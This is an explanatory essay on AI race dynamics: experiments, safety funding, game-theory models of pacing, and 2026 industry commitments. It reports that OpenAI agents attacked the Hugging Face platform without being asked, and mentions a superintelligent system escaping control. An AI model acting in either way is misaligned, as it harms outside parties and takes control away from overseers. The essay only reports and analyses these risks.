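In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple AI race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

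The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all of his or her earnings. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The loser faced no setback.

The two researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, but these failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

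The payoffs may partly explain this, because a high maximum risk is a weak deterrent when one unsafe move can win the race. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each gets 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe opponent wins the whole prize and can expect about 99, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the riskiest group.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, their odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high. People who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

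The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and disappeared in a slightly different analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead made them, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again on new participants. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people would endanger the public, since unsafe players risked only their own winnings.

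*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the same game and on versions with up to five players. It first checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels on the two choices, could change how they played.

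The models also had no common strategy. Two models could choose Unsafe about equally often but respond differently to a rival's last move or to being behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. The human results therefore don't carry over to AI models in general. If a company used language models to simulate a race, the results might reflect its prompts more than how its competitors would behave.

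### How much goes to safety

Figures for safety spending are uncertain, mainly because people disagree about what counts. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. In 2023, OpenAI promised one safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. That share is hard to convert into dollars, and OpenAI disbanded the team the next year. The British government started its AI safety taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, but the taskforce was also meant to build up the country's own AI capabilities.

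Donations are somewhat easier to track. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $354 million. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million.

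These three add up to just under half a billion dollars. Most of that is projected from six months of giving, some of the money may be counted more than once, and the sum leaves out other large donors. Still, it shows how much the field has grown since 2020. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that total spending on reducing AI risk that year was $10 million to $50 million.

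Half a billion dollars is about 0.07 percent of what the four largest data center builders planned to spend in 2026. Including developers' own safety budgets would raise that share, perhaps by a lot. Whether safety spending is too low depends on how large the risk is and how effectively more money would reduce it, so a low share isn't enough to show that it is.

### How much would be worth spending

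Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approached the question through the value that American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of the country's output per person. His rough formula for how much to spend, compared with how much to consume, multiplies three numbers:

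effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

= 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent.

The 180 is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption. The effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1 percent more reduces the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level.

The best level of spending is much higher in his full model. The main version assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within about ten years, and that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk. Spending an entire year's output would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive today.

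Nobody knows the right assumptions, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of output. In about two-thirds of the runs, spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile. In a third, the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. If the risk in his main version were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best amount would also be zero.

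One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $108 billion a year, so spending all their revenue on safety would still have fallen short of that amount. Better accounting of laboratory budgets would therefore not close the gap with Jones's figure.

But the figure could be far too high. Jones had to assume how much risk each dollar removes, and this is the least certain part of his estimate. Even if his average over a decade is right, the field might not have enough good projects or trained researchers to use $310 billion next year. His argument is a stronger case for spending much more than for spending any particular amount.

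### What customers, insurers and laws can do

Developers do have selfish reasons to work on safety. Customers want AI that does what they ask, and some safety techniques make products better. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers will pay for this kind of work without encouragement. Work that prevents rare disasters but has no effect on sales is the most likely to be underfunded, even when total safety spending looks high.

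Customers also reward only what they can see. They soon notice an AI agent that deletes their files, but they can't tell whether a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect companies that can check AI's work to have an advantage over their rivals, but also argue that AI work is getting cheaper much faster than human checking is. Companies then gain by using systems that nobody has properly checked, while other people bear part of the risk.

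Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. A developer worth $500 billion can pay for a $5 billion accident in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to prevent one. But it could pay for only 1 percent of the damage from a $50 trillion catastrophe, so the same threat may give it too little reason to prevent that.

Insurers may help with accidents between these extremes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, points out that insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, inspected their customers and paid for safety research. They have also sometimes underpriced policies to win business, or settled for paperwork. An insured company loses less from an accident and so has less reason to prevent one. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this weaker incentive.

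Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents, but doubts that the right kind will emerge unless the law requires it. He favors a single specialized insurer for the few leading developers, preferably one they own together. Such an insurer would have reason to fund research that all its members could use, since it would pay for an accident at any of them. But if its coverage were capped at $20 billion, lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save it only $20 million on average.

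An accident at one company can also damage the whole industry's reputation. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Askell and her coauthors describe it as more successful than a similar program in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator backs it. AI developers have the same interest in restraining their most careless rival, but each would prefer to leave the work to the others.

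A law can hold all developers to the same standard, so that careful developers don't fall behind less careful ones. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Regulators may struggle to enforce such rules, because even developers have trouble measuring how safe a model is, and a company may be able to move to a country with weaker rules.

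Laws of this kind also deal mainly with each developer's own precautions and don't pay for research that everyone can use. Jones raises the possibility of funding such research with a tax on AI chips. Americans spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, so a 1 percent tax on all of it would raise about $8.4 billion, roughly 17 times the combined giving projected for the three funders.

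## Why slowing AI development is itself a coordination problem

The five developers in the previous section each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one of them stops, the total risk falls only from 4.9 to 3.9 percent, and that developer loses its customers to the other four, who then have more money to race with. If all five stop, the risk disappears. Slowing down is therefore a joint project in which each developer loses ground by taking part and gets most of the benefit only if the others take part too.

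### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Those who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this assumption but identifies three dangers that might make winning little better than losing. A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack the leading country's data centers first. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people who commanded the system could overpower their own government.

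They illustrate this with the following payoffs to each country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

A country should hold back if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will hold back is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Above that level, the expected payoff from holding back, 10*p*, is greater than the expected payoff from not holding back, 2*p* + (1 − *p*).

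That threshold is low because of the numbers they picked, and a race that is a stag hunt can still require a great deal of trust. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

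Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how the game changes with the cost of a catastrophe. Two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth nothing. For evenly matched countries, the formulas and settings of their main example give these results:

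| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Prisoner's dilemma: both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Stag hunt: both race or both pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

Each player's choice depends on the losses it expects to bear itself. Suppose a company has $500 billion to lose and would gain $1 trillion by winning. If it counts only its own loss, a catastrophe would take away half as much as a win would bring, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that counted its citizens' lives would be in a different game. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, 34 times as much as a win worth $100 trillion. The same technology could therefore trap two companies in a race that neither of their governments would want. But the governments would have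 to believe the 15 percent risk estimate, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

An uneven race is harder to stop. If one country's lead is twice the advantage it could gain by racing, it can safely pause, but the trailing country may gamble on overtaking it. In this example, the trailing country keeps racing unless a catastrophe would be at least about 3.9 times as bad as a win would be good.

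### When a rival is sure to go ahead

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion with a calculation. Suppose deploying an advanced AI system costs 10 and has an even chance of being safe. Whoever deploys first gains 100 if the system is safe, but each side loses 500 if it isn't.

- The first to deploy expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 − 10 = −210.
- The other side expects −0.5 × 500 = −250.

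Each side would rather go first, even though it expects a terrible result. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this preference, because it lowers the expected payoffs of going first and of not going first by the same amount. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 500, both payoffs would fall by 2,250, and going first would still be better by 40.

It cancels because the calculation compares deploying with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0, far better than −210, so the result applies to a company that is already sure someone will go ahead. The paper contrasts this with a RAND study in which cooperation can be stable, and explains that RAND's players choose before the race begins. AI companies in 2026 were between these two cases, since they were already racing but could still change speed.

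A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent, the gain from going first rises from 40 to 100. In this case, a worse catastrophe gives the developer more reason to hurry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), denies that his company is rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices because recruits and customers prefer them. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices.

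Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to rush. If the second side got 40 of the 100, going first would be worth 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20 before counting the catastrophe, and coming second would also be worth 0.5 × 40 = 20.

### Firms that can watch each other and change speed

In the models so far, each side makes one decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at any time:

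1. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing).
2. Safety work advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1.
3. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen. Its *hazard*, *λ*, is roughly the chance of disaster per year. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
4. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

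Suppose that *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, that time is in years, and that the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. They start level with each other and with safety. If both pace themselves by moving at speed *g*, there is no danger, and their profits grow by *g*(*α* − *β*) = 0.05 a year. If both race, profits grow by 0.1 a year, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. As a multiple of its current yearly profit, each firm is then worth

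- both pace: 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67
- both race at a hazard of 0.08: 1/(0.2 − 0.1 + 0.08) = 5.56.

The two are equal at a hazard of 0.05. At 0.08, both firms prefer pacing, but if each had to choose one speed forever, their payoffs would be:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6.67, 6.67 | 3.03, 12.50 |
| **A races** | 12.50, 3.03 | 5.56, 5.56 |

Slowing AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that slows down alone loses profit to its rival and is in just as much danger, because the faster firm determines the hazard.

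The game changes when firms can respond to each other. Suppose each firm paces itself as long as the other does, and otherwise races. A firm that speeds up then gains no lead, because its rival speeds up at once, and its payoff falls from 6.67 to 5.56. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium. Racing is one too, because a firm gains nothing by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. As in a stag hunt, both firms prefer pacing, which makes it possible but doesn't guarantee it.

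The table shows what happens at other hazards. Its last column comes from a version of the model with secrecy.

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Stable when progress is visible | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6.67 | 7.14 | Racing only | None |
| 0.06 | 6.67 | 6.25 | Racing or pacing | 0.7 years |
| 0.08 | 6.67 | 5.56 | Racing or pacing | 2.2 years |
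| 0.12 | 6.67 | 4.55 | Racing or pacing | 6.8 years |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only | Any length |

The boundaries between the three regions are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.05 and (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.15. Below the first boundary, the danger is too small for the firms to give up faster growth. Above the second, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival were certain to keep racing, because the leader's own speed sets the hazard until the rival catches up.

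Secrecy matters because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. In this version, a model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. A firm can race throughout the delay, before its rival reacts, and keep the lead it builds. At a hazard of 0.08, racing this way is worthwhile if the delay is longer than about 2.2 years. The lengths in the table depend on made-up growth rates, so companies can't use them to judge how much secrecy is safe. But they illustrate why Fudenberg and Koh think firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

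Coordinating to slow down also requires firms to start with AI capabilities close to the level that safety work has reached. If both firms' capabilities are already ahead of safety, they have to stop growing until safety catches up, and the firms are in danger the whole time. At a hazard of 0.08, both firms would rather keep racing than pause for more than about 1.6 years.

Firms give up less by pacing when safety work is faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so racing is no longer stable at a hazard of 0.08. This result is more encouraging than those from models in which better safety research leads developers to take more risk. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed however fast the firms move, although safety researchers may need capable models to study. They also count only the firms' lost profits. Pacing would be easier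 to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### What the companies did in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and by September the statement had 1,386 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

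One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A private survey could have found the same opinions but wouldn't have shown each signer who else agreed. The statement calls for the means to slow down but doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of better AI and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Fudenberg and Koh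 report that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, soon expressed support, as did Elon Musk.

These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies will do, because a company that hopes its rivals will slow down first also has reason to praise joint restraint. In the Barcelona experiment, most players of the prisoner's dilemma promised to cooperate, but few of them kept that promise.

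Anthropic promised to take the first of Amodei's steps without waiting for others, and has begun working with evaluators. This step provides the kind of visibility that makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It requires Anthropic to give up some secrecy but not to slow down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments dated September 29. According to Amodei, it encouraged similar steps across the industry.

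#### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic went further and announced that it was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei, quoted in the same post, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

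*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate of the effect by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Both assessments can be right, since a six-week delay may be expensive for one company and still give the world very little extra time.

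Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving AI. Amodei wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated what such waiting periods would achieve if companies kept to them throughout the coming acceleration.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
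|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and got similar results, so their work isn't independent support. They explain that a waiting period gains so little because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", and neither waiting period would gain nearly that much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

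However, a small step can also help a company in a stag hunt find out whether its rivals will follow, and the company loses only two weeks if they don't.

#### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, as Mowshowitz notes, and it proposed limits of its own on the day Anthropic announced its delay. But companies can all want to slow down and still fail to agree on how. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar game, in which two friends want to meet for coffee but prefer different coffee shops. Either shop would do, but one of them has to give way. Similarly, the limit AI companies choose can decide which of them has to slow down first.

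### Promises that depend on rivals

A company afraid to slow down alone could promise to slow down only if others do. Katzke and Futerman point out that in a stag hunt, one believable promise is enough, because the other side then does best to cooperate. Such a promise works like an assurance contract, except that a company whose rivals drop out halfway can't get back the months it has lost. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any promise could bind a country that thought its survival was at stake. They put more trust in verification, which lets each side see a violation in time to respond.

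Some conditions can instead weaken restraint, like the one in Anthropic's proposals that would let it lower its safeguards if a rival is careless. But the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on a similar threat. Each firm holds back because it knows its rival would otherwise race. The clause works as a threat only if it concerns something rivals can see and would want to avoid. If companies can't see each other's unreleased models, a false rumor that one of them has stopped holding back could restart the race.

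Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

### China

Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian countries must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going at full speed, a slowdown by American companies alone could therefore last a year at most before they lost their lead, but Amodei hopes to gain one or two years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an agreement with China almost unavoidable.

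The United States could also extend its lead by slowing China down, and Amodei wants to keep restrictions on AI chip exports. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a country far behind may be more willing to gamble, so a longer American lead could make defeat less likely without reducing the world's risk of an accident. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who signed the July statement, wrote that controlling the pace "works only if it is done internationally".

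An agreement would need inspections, which can be hard to accept because they may reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that satellites can see, and that countries could keep these separate from military computers. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. Deciding what to forbid would also be hard. Amodei notes that AI companies have used AI for years in routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data, so there is no obvious line between ordinary work and AI that builds its own successor.

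### Whether coordination is really so hard

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people give up on coordination too easily. Societies have often held back from valuable technologies without a world government forcing them to. Her examples include human cloning and vaccines against strep A bacteria, which American regulators kept out of human trials for decades. She also questioned whether racing is in anyone's interest, since a developer who expected AI to kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first.

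Her second point is strongest for a developer whose own work makes a catastrophe more likely, and weaker for one that thinks its rivals will cause the same catastrophe anyway. There was also less to give up in her examples, since few companies were earning billions from human cloning when governments restricted it. But five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, few enough for their leaders to meet in one room, so in that respect AI is easier to coordinate on than many other technologies.

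### Antitrust law and the advantage to incumbents

Those leaders might need legal advice, because competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break antitrust law, which exists to protect customers from such agreements. An agreement to delay more powerful AI could resemble the one American carmakers were accused of using to delay pollution controls. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

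The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement, because each responds to what it sees the other do. Antitrust law generally treats this more leniently than an agreement, but companies that showed each other their unreleased models might still arouse suspicion. Independent evaluators could reduce that risk by reporting only whether each company is keeping to its stated pace. A law that sets the same limits for every company would avoid it.

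Another objection to such a law, which Fudenberg and Koh attribute to the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, among others, is that government intervention may mainly protect established companies and their profits. Established companies could gain. In the example with a hazard of 0.08, each firm is worth 20 percent more when both pace themselves, even before counting any benefit from rules that keep out new competitors. But this doesn't show that the danger is invented, because the firms gain by avoiding a disaster.

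A slowdown can protect the leading companies or help others catch up, depending on whom it slows. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting while a firm that is behind keeps racing. Amodei's proposed waiting period would similarly apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so smaller companies could use the time to catch up. Requiring expensive audits or licenses for every developer would instead protect the leaders, because a company with billions in revenue can afford them far more easily than a new one can.
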